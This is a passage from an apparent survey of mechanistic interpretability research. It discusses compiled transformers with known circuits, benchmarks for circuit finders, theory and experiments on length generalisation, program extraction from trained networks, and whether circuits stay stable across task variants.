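The shortcuts should also vary in how hard they are to detect. For example, a shortcut could find the input's length but treat any length above five as five. It would be right on every input of up to five letters and wrong on all longer ones, so a tester who didn't try longer inputs would miss it.

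No published study seems to have compiled such pairs and used them to score a test. The closest parallel uses networks trained in the usual way. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) trained one-layer transformers to reverse strings of 31 to 40 a's and b's. The networks were nearly perfect on new strings of those lengths but failed on shorter and longer ones. When the training strings had 21 to 30 letters instead, the errors moved with the range. Networks trained only to copy a string, or to swap its a's and b's, often still worked on shorter strings. Unlike reversal, neither task requires reading from a position that depends on the string's length.

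A reversal shortcut would behave this way, though one fixed rule like 4 − i could not cover ten different lengths. The networks might have learned a separate rule for each. Zavoral and colleagues suggest that the attention needed for reversal depends heavily on the length, but they analysed only the outputs, so the networks' method remains unknown. If researchers planted a shortcut in a network, they could compare its behaviour with a known method.

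### Are compiled networks too artificial?

Writing RASP programs by hand is slow, which at first limited the use of compiled networks. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 programs with their compiled transformers, the largest of which has 2.7 million weights. The tasks include sorting, finding the median and recognising palindromes. GPT-4 wrote 49 of the programs correctly, and the researchers wrote the rest. They checked each generated program, and then its compiled network, against ordinary Python code on 1,000 inputs of 1 to 10 items. The fixed-position reversal program would have failed this check because it works at only one length.

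Several of these programs contain a number that could serve as a task parameter. One checks whether the inputs are divisible by 3, and another sets every value below 3 to zero. In both cases 3 is a default, so recompiling with other numbers would produce new task families.

Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them. They argue that a method that can explain trained networks should also explain compiled ones, which are simpler, but that success on compiled networks may not carry over to trained ones. Lindner and colleagues agree that success may not carry over, but they are less sure that a method that works on trained networks should work on compiled ones, because it might rely on some feature that only trained networks have.

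Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. Most of them are zero, and every quantity has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks often pack many quantities into the same ones. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training a matrix to compress the residual stream while keeping all the other weights fixed. The "x" network still worked when its residual stream was compressed from 14 dimensions to 6.

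A sorting network also kept nearly perfect accuracy after compression, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as before. The original network had a separate dimension for each position that a number could move to, while the compressed one seemed to represent the position by the size of a single value. The program therefore no longer described exactly how the network worked, and checking the network's answers would not have revealed the change.

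#### Training a network to follow a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) took another approach. They trained new transformers from scratch but forced them to divide up the work as a compiled network does. Their starting point was interchange intervention training, an earlier method from Geiger and colleagues, which works as follows:

1. Assign each component of the compiled network to a component of the new one.
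2. Run both networks on two inputs. In each network, patch one matching component from the second run into the first.
3. Adjust the new network's weights until its output after the swap matches the compiled network's output after the same swap.

For reversal, copying the length from a six-letter run into the run on "abcde" should make both networks produce "–edcb".

This method's weakness is that it never tests components without an assigned role. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and the assigned component does exactly that, while two others add x and −x, which cancel out. The network passes every test that swaps the assigned component's activations, but swapping those of either other component can make the output wrong. Strict interchange intervention training therefore also copies activations into unassigned components and penalises the network if the answer changes.

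InterpBench contains 86 networks. The circuits in 85 of them come from RASP programs, including 59 from TracrBench. The other network completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name.

Gupta and colleagues evaluated the method mainly on 16 of the networks. Without the extra penalty, components outside the intended circuit often affected the answer, but with it, patching those components or replacing their activations with an average had very little effect. In the example the researchers plotted, the weights were distributed much like those of an ordinary trained network.

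Components outside the circuit did matter when the activations were set to zero. Gupta and colleagues say that the circuits may not be entirely true, but also that many researchers consider this kind of ablation unreliable. The strict penalty does allow the problem, because a component that produces the same output on every training input will pass even if the rest of the network needs that value. Swapping two identical values changes nothing. The length head goes undetected at length five for the same reason.

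This matters for any test that changes a task parameter. Gupta and colleagues point out that an unassigned component may stop being constant on inputs outside the training distribution. It could then affect the answer, and the known circuit would no longer be a complete account of the network.

### How well do circuit finders do?

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 networks to compare methods that search for circuits automatically:

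- ACDC patches the connections between components and discards those that make little difference to the output.
- Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible while preserving its behaviour. One version masks components and another masks connections.
- Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each connection from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. A more careful version, with integrated gradients, combines measurements at several points between two inputs.

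They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. This score, the AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

ACDC did significantly better than every method except attribution patching with integrated gradients. Plain attribution patching performed poorly. A randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen component-level probing score about 74% of the time (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, on circuits people had worked out by hand, had found ACDC and probing about equally good.

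Gupta and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients work as well as ACDC on these tasks, but 16 networks are too few to rule out a moderate difference. They also found that gradients in the InterpBench networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap in the validation set gave the right output. The small gradients could explain why probing and plain attribution patching did badly. If so, the low scores are partly due to the training method, and both techniques might do better on ordinary networks. Lindner and colleagues warned about this kind of problem.

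*MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), mostly uses ordinary language models and measures how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. The researchers added one network trained in the InterpBench style because they could score individual connections as right or wrong only if they already knew the circuit.

#### Learning from known circuits

Known circuits can also serve as training data. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, trained a graph neural network, which passes information along the links of a graph, to recognise the connections that belong to a circuit. They used 25 cases for training and choosing the settings, then tested it on 16 others. Its median AUROC was 0.946. The median was 0.926 when no information passed along the graph, so most of the performance came from features of the individual connections.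 Another method, which they fitted separately to each network, scored 0.950.

Tan and colleagues applied strict interchange intervention training to 30 further programs from TracrBench. Only eight of the resulting networks passed the check that the training had worked. The networks available for this research may therefore overrepresent programs that are easy to train in this way.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) studied whether language-model agents can explain a circuit once it has been found. They labelled 163 components in 84 InterpBench networks with their roles, such as detecting a token or combining two values. The agents then examined each component, proposed a role and tested it with interventions.

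One task multiplies every number by the length of the input, so 2, 4, 6 becomes 6, 12, 18. Multiplying by three gives the same result for this example, so a program that always multiplied by three would be another good planted shortcut. Any input of a different length would expose it.

An agent's correct description of the task was weak evidence that it had understood the network. Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the tasks without their step-by-step procedure. It described the task correctly about 77% of the time, as often as the structured agent with the same underlying model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four cases it inferred the answer from the examples without loading the network.

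### Known at which level?

A RASP program describes a network at the level of whole attention heads and MLPs, and a description at another level may be quite different. The general reversal program subtracts each position from the length. But Tracr represents lengths and positions as separate categories, and an MLP that combines two categories works as a lookup table. The compiled network therefore looks up the entry for length 5 and position 0 instead of calculating 5 − 1 − 0. With a maximum length of five, 15 combinations of length and position can occur, and with a maximum of ten there are 55.

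The program is general, but each network compiled from it has memorised one of the steps as a table. Compiling for a longer maximum length produces a larger table by the same rule, so the program is a good explanation of the whole family of networks, even though no single network could go beyond its own table.

The choice of level also affects how researchers score a circuit finder. InterpBench marks whole heads and MLPs as right or wrong, so a method could get a perfect score without showing how a head represents the length. Comparisons between circuits have similar problems. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found that two networks seemed to share many attention heads or few, depending on the rule for breaking ties between equally ranked heads.

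### From small programs to trained language models

The programs are much simpler than what language models do. Most TracrBench programs use 3 to 10 RASP operations, and each InterpBench network performs a single task. RASP programs also give definite outputs, while many components of language models only make some tokens a little more or less likely. Even the standard RASP calculation of length assumes that every position can attend to the whole input. In most language models a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and under that restriction the calculation no longer gives the length.

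Lindner and colleagues therefore regard success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method. Gupta and colleagues take the same view of InterpBench and expect methods that fail on its small networks to fail on large language models too.

Khan and colleagues tested how well results transfer by giving three of their agents a circuit from Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. The circuit has ten components and adds three numbers. The agents' scores on the two kinds of network were:

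| Model behind the agent | Correct task descriptions, InterpBench networks | Components explained correctly, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 1 of 10 |

The different measures in the two columns don't explain Gemini's fall from first place to last, because Gemini was also slightly ahead at describing individual components in the InterpBench networks. In the Llama circuit, it often mistook signals that only correlated with the answer for causes of it. The researchers had deliberately kept some components that looked important but had little causal effect. The result shows that a lead on networks with known circuits can disappear on an ordinary network, though one circuit isn't enough to rank the three models in general.

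## Does success on longer inputs show that the general procedure was learned?

Length is the easiest task parameter to change, because a trained network can usually process a longer input with the same weights. A network with a general procedure should show length generalisation, which is correct performance on inputs longer than any in training. A shortcut tied to the trained lengths should fail on those inputs. However, a network can pass at every length tested while using a shortcut, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to its procedure.

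### Counting instead of stepping

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. A simple procedure that works on strings of any length is to read one symbol at a time and flip a single stored bit at every 1. This procedure is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and one update per symbol.

A transformer can't copy this procedure directly, because it has a fixed number of layers and a string of 100 symbols needs 100 updates. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that far fewer layers are enough. One method combines neighbouring updates in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and repeats until one remains, which takes about seven rounds for 100 updates. Parity needs only one layer, in which attention adds up the 1s in the whole string at once and the MLP then computes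 whether the total is even.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to imitate 19 automata on random strings of length 100. For every automaton, the best network got over 99% accuracy on new strings. The networks saw at most a million of the 2¹⁰⁰ or more possible strings, so they had not simply memorised the answers.

The counting method is weakest at its last step. An MLP has no built-in way to tell even numbers from odd ones, so it has to learn the answer for each total. About half the symbols in training were 1s, so most strings contained between 40 and 60 of them. Even a million such strings would almost certainly not include one with 80.

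Liu and colleagues therefore tested the parity networks on strings with a different share of 1s. Accuracy fell as the share moved away from one half, and the networks failed on totals absent from training. This fits the counting method. A network that flipped a bit at every 1 would be as accurate on eighty 1s as on fifty. Unfamiliar positions can't explain the failure, since the share of 1s can change without the string getting longer. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings, where the positions and the totals are new.

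Liu and colleagues call a method a "shortcut" if it needs far fewer layers than the automaton needs steps. Such a computational shortcut can be exact. For example, a network that has learned whether each total from 0 to 100 is even makes no mistakes on strings of up to 100 symbols. If it has learned only the totals that were common in training, it also has a statistical shortcut, which is right on familiar strings but unreliable on others.

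LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state, kept perfect accuracy on both tests. Transformers did too when Liu and colleagues trained them to write out the state after every symbol and biased their attention towards recent positions.

### Predicting which tasks will generalise

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* proposes a way to predict which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs. A program in RASP-L, the paper's restricted version of RASP, can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving them. The paper argues that position encodings supporting such arithmetic on 20 tokens are unlikely to support it on 50.

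According to the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single transformer, with one set of weights, can solve the task at every length.
- The solution can be written as a simple RASP-L program.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them but fails on other inputs.

The last condition is meant to exclude shortcuts, and one experiment shows why it matters. The task was to count from one number to another, so that 2 and 5 give 2, 3, 4, 5. Networks trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers could count through 100 almost perfectly, but those trained on sequences of a single length did not generalise at all.

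Networks also generalised well on three other tasks with short programs: sorting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying strings of distinct symbols. They failed on addition, parity and copying with repeated symbols, for which the researchers had no simple program. On addition and parity, they did no better than chance on inputs five tokens longer than those in training.

The two copying tasks show how a small change can remove the need for arithmetic on positions. If every symbol is distinct, the network can find the symbol it just wrote and write the one that came next in the original. With repeated symbols, it has to keep track of its place. The need to track position may also be why the networks that Zavoral and colleagues trained to reverse strings of a's and b's failed outside the trained lengths.

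The conjecture is about behaviour, and the paper doesn't claim that a network which generalises has weights resembling the RASP-L program. A correct prediction is therefore only indirect evidence about the network's algorithm.

### A version precise enough for proofs

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a more precisely defined language. Its programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. For example, a program can test whether a string of brackets is balanced by checking that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and that the two totals are equal at the end.

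They proved that an idealised learner generalises on any task that has a C-RASP program. For each length n, this learner chooses the simplest transformer that is right on every input up to length n/2, where simplicity depends partly on the number of layers and the size of the weights. Only finitely many algorithms are simple enough to be chosen, and each wrong one eventually fails on some input. Once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is therefore right on all inputs up to length n. Ordinary training sees only a sample of the inputs and doesn't search for the simplest network, so the proof doesn't directly apply to it.

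The predictions depend on how the network receives information about position:

- Without position encodings, the program can use only counts.
- With learned absolute encodings, which give each position its own trained vector, the program can also refer to nearby positions or to a repeating pattern, such as odd and even positions.

A program that can tell odd positions from even ones can check whether a string of a's has even length, but a program that only compares counts can't. No C-RASP program of either kind can compute parity, because the position no longer determines the number of 1s once other symbols are mixed in.

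Huang, Yang and colleagues trained networks on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages (sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise). The training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and the test inputs had 51 to 100 or 101 to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Networks with learned encodings generalised on the 13 and failed on the four. Networks without encodings succeeded wherever a program that uses only counts exists. The results on the eight tasks also matched the theory.

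However, they chose each network's settings partly by its performance on lengths up to 100, so only lengths 101 to 150 were new. This selection also favoured networks that had already generalised to some extent. The results show that networks can generalise on these tasks, but not how often ordinary training leads them to do so.

### How long is long enough?

The proof shows that some training length is sufficient but not which one, and the length matters in practice. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on 15-digit sums could not add 20-digit numbers, although training on 30 digits allowed some generalisation to 60.

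They proved that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length for C-RASP in general, even given a limit on the program's size. This already holds for programs with two levels of counting, and therefore for transformers with two or more layers.

The proof uses C-RASP programs that encode equations in whole numbers. Each program accepts a string only if the counts of certain symbols solve its equation. If the equation has a solution, the program differs from one that rejects every string, but only on strings long enough to contain the required numbers of symbols. If we could calculate a length by which any difference must appear, we could decide whether the equation has a solution by checking every string up to that length. Mathematicians have proved that no general method for deciding this exists.

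The result also limits what tests can prove. If a researcher knows only that a network runs some C-RASP program below a certain size, they generally can't calculate a length at which success would prove that the program is correct at every length. But this is a worst-case result, and errors in most programs of practical interest may appear at much shorter lengths.

Real computers store numbers with limited precision, and Yang and colleagues did find a sufficient length for fixed-precision transformers. It grows exponentially with the size of the program, and they proved that some programs need strings that long. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) also focuses on fixed-precision transformers and argues that C-RASP is too broad for useful bounds.

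Parity on strings with at most 50 ones shows why program size matters. A C-RASP program can solve this task by listing all the even numbers up to 50, so the theory predicts that transformers will eventually generalise. In experiments they don't, although they generalise almost perfectly when they only have to check whether a count exceeds some limit.

Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, point out that the parity program needs a longer list as the limit rises, whereas the comparison only needs a number with more digits. They proved that a training sample exponential in the size of the program is enough. That sample grows exponentially with the limit for parity but only polynomially for the comparison. This is an upper bound, so parity may not need a sample that large.

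### Extracting a program from a trained network

The studies so far judged networks mainly by their answers. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the programs from the weights.

They first translate the whole network into D-RASP, a version of RASP whose operations match those of real attention heads and MLPs. To do this, they trace every path that information about tokens and positions can take through the layers, and give each path its own variable. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation, which rescales the activations at each position by an amount that depends on their values.

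The resulting program is usually too long to read. The program for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent symbol in a string has 16,201,616 lines. The researchers therefore remove the parts that have little effect on the answers by replacing variables with constants, a form of ablation. Where possible, they also replace the remaining tables of weights with simple operations such as "read the previous position".

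An extraction counts as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs of up to 150 tokens, the program makes the same prediction as the network at every position that training scored. The 16-million-line program shrank to three lines. The program extracted from a one-layer network for the same task started with 56 lines and shrank to an equivalent three-line program.

The extracted programs include:

- **Most frequent symbol.** Attention averages over the string, which gives each symbol's share of it. The symbol with the largest share becomes the answer.
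- **Copying distinct symbols.** One attention step labels each position with the symbol before it. Another finds the position whose label matches the symbol just written and copies the symbol there. In 14, 23, 6, 9, the position of 6 has the label 23, so the network writes 6 after 23.
- **Brackets nested at most four deep.** Attention calculates the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. Another opening bracket is allowed if the opening share exceeds the closing share by less than four times the marker's share.

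The bracket program uses the marker's share of the sequence as a unit of measurement because the marker occurs exactly once. After three opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 0.6 for opening brackets, 0.2 for closing brackets and 0.2 for the marker. The difference between opening and closing brackets is 0.4, which is twice the marker's share, so the current depth is two. The same calculation works at any length.

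Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens. For the eight tasks on which some network generalised, they also trained ten networks from different random starting weights, not always with the best network's architecture. The last two columns show how many of these ten exceeded 90% accuracy on lengths 101 to 150 and how many yielded a program:

| Task | Best accuracy, lengths 101–150 | Generalised | Program extracted |
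|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 99.7% | 10 | 10 |
| Majority of 0s or 1s | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 97.9% | 0 | 2 |
| Sorting | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Counting between two numbers | 99.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Copying distinct symbols | 99.1% | 7 | 7 |
| Reversing distinct symbols | 99.6% | 8 | 9 |
| Copying with no repeated pair of neighbours | 99.8% | 10 | 7 |
| Copying with repeated symbols | 0% | – | – |
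| Parity | 63.2% | – | – |
| Binary addition | 0% | – | – |

They extracted a program from the best network for each of the first eight tasks, but from none of the networks for the last three. They also trained networks on the 17 regular languages. Fourteen of these networks generalised, and nine of the 14 yielded a program. The three that did not generalise yielded none.

An extracted program is much better evidence of a general procedure than accuracy alone, because it describes steps that apply at every length, whereas most circuits describe inputs of one particular length. But a short program can also describe a network that doesn't solve the task reliably. Two networks for interleaved majorities yielded programs although neither reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs.

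### When no short program can be extracted

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues suggest that networks which fail on longer inputs usually contain no short program. But they acknowledge that their method can miss one, and several of their results show that a failed extraction is only weak evidence that no such program exists.

Five language networks had 100% accuracy on lengths 101 to 150, but the method could not extract programs from them because it could not replace their layer normalisation. One of these networks recognised brackets nested at most three deep. The researchers had extracted programs for depths of two, four and twelve, and changing one number in the depth-four program makes it correct for depth three. So a short program for the task exists, but the failed extraction doesn't show whether this network uses it.

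It is harder to extract a matching program from a network that fails on longer inputs, because the program has to reproduce the network's wrong answers, which may follow no simple rule. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues examined six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but did badly on lengths 101 to 150. When they required the program to match the network only up to length 50, they could extract programs from three of the six. Those three networks followed a short program up to that length but did something else on longer inputs. No program could be extracted from the other three even then, so matching wrong answers on long inputs was not the only obstacle.

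Another of the five languages raises a problem for the theory. It consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0, such as 1022. Huang, Yang and colleagues proved that four languages have no C-RASP program, and this is one of them with the symbols renamed. Their networks had failed on it, but the later network got every test string of 101 to 150 symbols right.

The network may have learned a general procedure that C-RASP can't express, or it may have a shortcut that the test strings didn't expose. Suppose it looks back over only the last ten symbols. It can go wrong only if all ten are 2s, which happens at about one position in 59,000 in a string of random symbols. Longer random strings would hardly help expose this shortcut, so the test would need strings with longer runs of 2s.

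### Unfamiliar positions

A network can also contain the right procedure but fail because the input's position information is unfamiliar. Learned position vectors, like number embeddings, stay close to random if training never uses them.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* and both studies led by Huang avoid this problem by placing training examples at random points in a longer window, so every position vector gets trained. The failures in these studies therefore can't be due to untrained vectors.

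Even with random starting points, some pairs of positions never occur together in training. In inputs of 50 tokens, no two positions are more than 49 apart, so the network is never trained on how strongly position 140 should attend to position 10. Their vectors might happen to match and draw attention to the wrong place. The idealised learner in the C-RASP proof has a penalty that discourages such accidental matches. Ordinary training doesn't, although Huang, Yang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights have a similar effect in wide networks.

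For parity, Liu and colleagues tried randomly shifting the positions in training and, separately, removing the position encodings. Both changes improved accuracy on longer strings, but neither made it perfect, which suggests that position is not the only problem. The unfamiliar totals of 1s would explain the remaining errors. Removing encodings can also take away information that the right procedure needs, as in the rule about strings of even length.

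#### Two obstacles in addition

Experiments on addition separated the problem of finding the right digits from that of carrying. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* describes networks that received a letter before each digit, with digits in the same column sharing a letter. For example, 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7. The networks could then match digits by letter instead of by position.

With these hints, networks generalised to longer random sums, which they had not done at all without them. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from difficulty finding the right digits.

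But random sums rarely contain long chains of carries. On 50-digit sums with the longest possible chain, like a longer version of 381 + 619, networks that wrote the leading digit first failed completely. Most networks that wrote the units first got these sums right once their training included numbers of more than 40 digits. They could work out each carry from the digit they had just written, while a network that starts with the leading digit has to follow the whole chain at once.

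The networks that wrote the leading digit first had therefore learned a method that worked for random sums but not for long carries. When the researchers added more long carries to the training data, these networks also generalised to the hardest sums. The tests on longer random sums had shown that the hints worked, but not that the networks could carry correctly.

#### More steps for longer inputs

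Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, changed the architecture instead. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, and the number of rounds can grow with the input. For parity, each round only has to combine one more symbol with the answer so far, so a string of n symbols takes n rounds. Adding two n-digit binary numbers takes n + 1 rounds.

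The networks had no position encodings and were trained on the inputs, the final answers and the number of rounds, but not the intermediate results. Fan and colleagues report that the networks generalised to longer inputs better than the alternatives tested. After training, they can either be given the number of rounds or stop when they are most confident in their answer.

The looped transformer's success on longer inputs doesn't show that ordinary transformers already had the right procedure and failed only because of their position encodings. A looped transformer can take as many steps as the step-by-step procedure requires, while an ordinary transformer needs a method that works with a fixed number of layers. The training also supplied part of the solution by specifying how the number of rounds should grow with input length.

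### Shifting the step index

He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, describe a way to use short inputs to check whether a network's answers depend on position. Their network, which is not a transformer, has a trained controller that stores records in a memory and retrieves them using cyclic counters. In one experiment, the controller also received the number of the current step.

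Researchers trained the network on inputs of up to 40 symbols. They then increased the step number by as much as 460 on inputs of 31 to 40 symbols, leaving everything else unchanged. If this changes the answers, the network relies on the step number, which will take unfamiliar values on long inputs.

| Task | Answers changed by the shift | Accuracy at length 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal, duplication and stack operations | At most 0.05% | 100% |
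| Modular arithmetic | 33% to 55% | 29% to 67% |

Modular arithmetic doesn't require the step number, and a version of the network that didn't receive it stayed exact on inputs of length 500. This is good evidence that unnecessary information about position can make a network fail on long inputs even when it could otherwise have learned a general procedure.

He and Wu also trained ordinary transformers on 15 tasks. None of the 19 runs that succeeded on the trained lengths averaged 99% accuracy on lengths 41 to 500. The researchers didn't apply the shift test to these runs. For a transformer with learned encodings, a similar test would move a short input to a later starting position. Networks trained with random starting positions should pass easily, because they have already been trained at every starting position.

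Passing would also not rule out failures caused by other quantities that grow with the input. A parity network could ignore positions and still fail on a string with eighty 1s. Researchers could check for this by patching the network's internal count of 1s, or by testing it on strings of a familiar length that contain unusually many 1s.

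## When the parameter changes, does the explanation still hold?

An explanation can fail at a new value of the task parameter even if the network still gives the right answers. The network may use different components there, or the explanation may describe only the inputs researchers used to develop it. Researchers can check by recovering a circuit at each value and comparing the circuits. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because a network can use different circuits for the same procedure or similar circuits for different procedures.

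### Sixty-four kinds of addition

Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, divided addition into 64 tasks by how many digits each number has, from one to eight. For example, 481 + 27 belongs to the three-digit plus two-digit task. They tested Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model, on 1,000 sums from each task.

The model's accuracy at addition fell as the numbers got longer, and it did better when the longer number came first. From this pattern, the researchers proposed three groups: sums of equally long numbers, sums that include a one-digit number, and all the rest. They then patched each attention head's output from a run on one sum into a run on another and measured how far this restored the first sum's answer. Sums in the same group generally relied on similar heads, although the one-digit group split in two according to which number was longer.

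Sun and colleagues call the changes between groups "algorithmic phase transitions", but their evidence is about structure. They patched only attention heads because they assumed that MLPs mainly retrieve facts. Several studies of other language models, however, have traced much of the addition to MLP neurons. Different heads might therefore deliver the digits to the same adding mechanism.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, repeated the comparison with MLPs included, which gave more than 79,000 connections. Each connection e gets a score for each task:

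c(e) = average of [L(network without e) − L(full network)]

Here L is a measure of performance, and the average runs over many sums. Sun calls the complete list of scores a soft circuit, because it doesn't divide connections into those inside and outside the circuit.

To compare two tasks, Sun ranked the connections by score and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. If five connections rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in one task and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in another, the correlation is 0.8.

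Circuit stability is the extent to which a model's soft circuit stays the same across the parts of a task. Suppose S is one way of dividing the task, and we pick two parts, s and s′, at random according to how common they are. If K is the similarity of their soft circuits, a model is ε-circuit stable when

inf E[K(c_s, c_s′)] > ε

where E is the average over such pairs and inf is the lowest value over all the divisions S that we consider.

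Weighting by frequency can matter a lot. If we choose both numbers uniformly at random from 1 to 99,999,999, about 90% of them have eight digits, and two random addition problems belong to the same one of the 64 tasks 67% of the time. The model would then have a stability of about 0.67 even if its circuits for different tasks were uncorrelated. For addition, Sun avoided this problem by comparing the tasks pair by pair.

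At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the 64 tasks formed about five families: numbers of equal length, numbers whose lengths differ by one, a longer first number, a longer second number, and a one-digit second number. The number of families depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4 there was only one, and close to 1 each task formed its own family. Rank correlation also gives unimportant connections as much weight as important ones. The circuits Sun drew contained the 200 highest-scoring connections, only about 0.25% of the ranking.

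Swapping the lengths of the two numbers could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. With 1,000 sums per task, chance would typically account for about two. The order of the numbers doesn't affect the carries or the answer, so the model evidently handles the two orders differently. It might still use one procedure that goes wrong more often in one order, and Sun acknowledges that different soft circuits can carry out the same procedure.

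Stability isn't always desirable either. Sun gave another small model, phi-1.5, logical expressions to evaluate. If "not" is the only operator, brackets never change the answer. Even so, the model used different circuits with and without them, and its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added brackets. With "and", brackets can matter, since not (True and False) is true but (not True) and False is false. A model that handles brackets correctly may need a different circuit for these expressions, and phi-1.5's accuracy was steadier on them.

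### Different circuits that do the same job

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and varied the frequency of the input words. The model saw a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and had to continue with D. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture. For each of these five conditions, they used ACDC to extract three circuits from each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

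Circuits from different bands shared slightly fewer connections than circuits from the same band, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were bigger. These differences looked like specialisation, but circuits extracted from different samples of the same band also differed. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits from a band, although each circuit worked about as well on the other two samples as on its own.

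Bayat Makou and colleagues then added the connections found in only one band to the core that all five conditions shared. If these connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly in their own band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points in their own band and by 73 in the others. The researchers call this pattern "phantom specialization". A likely cause is that the model has several routes for the same information, and small differences in the data determine which of them ACDC keeps.

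Whole circuits didn't always transfer equally well in both directions. In the largest model, circuits for less common words got 92.1% accuracy on more common ones, but only 71.7% the other way. The researchers link this to size, because the larger circuits tended to include the connections of the smaller ones.

Some of Sun's five families might be spurious in this way too. We could check by running the circuit for sums with a longer first number on sums with a longer second number, and by measuring how well the scores from two random samples of the same task agree. However, the four larger Pythia models could copy words from every band with at least 92.9% accuracy, whereas Gemma's accuracy depended strongly on the order of the numbers. So something that affects the answer does change in Gemma, even if we can't identify it from the list of connections.

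### Shared circuits for unrelated tasks

Finding a similar circuit at a new parameter value is weak evidence that the model uses the same algorithm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits from five language models for six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, removing a different task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one extraction method and 5.4 with another.

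They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components two circuits share by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.56 between circuits that the first method extracted for different tasks, but was only 0.23 between circuits that the two methods extracted for the same task. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

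Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that addition did not share with another task, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition, compared with an average of 25% on the other tasks.

Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task. Removing a task's own neurons lowered performance by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's. But these circuits varied from one example to the next. With the first method, neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for heads and MLP blocks. So comparing neurons at two parameter values may show large differences simply because we used different examples, while comparing whole blocks may show large similarities because the model uses those blocks for nearly everything.

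### Digits, words and code

Instead of changing the numbers, researchers can change how the problem is written. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 language models the same sums and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format, they took the top 1% of MLP units by estimated effect on the answer and compared these with the units for digits:

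| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

The overlap is again a Jaccard index. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.005, so even the Italian figure is well above chance.

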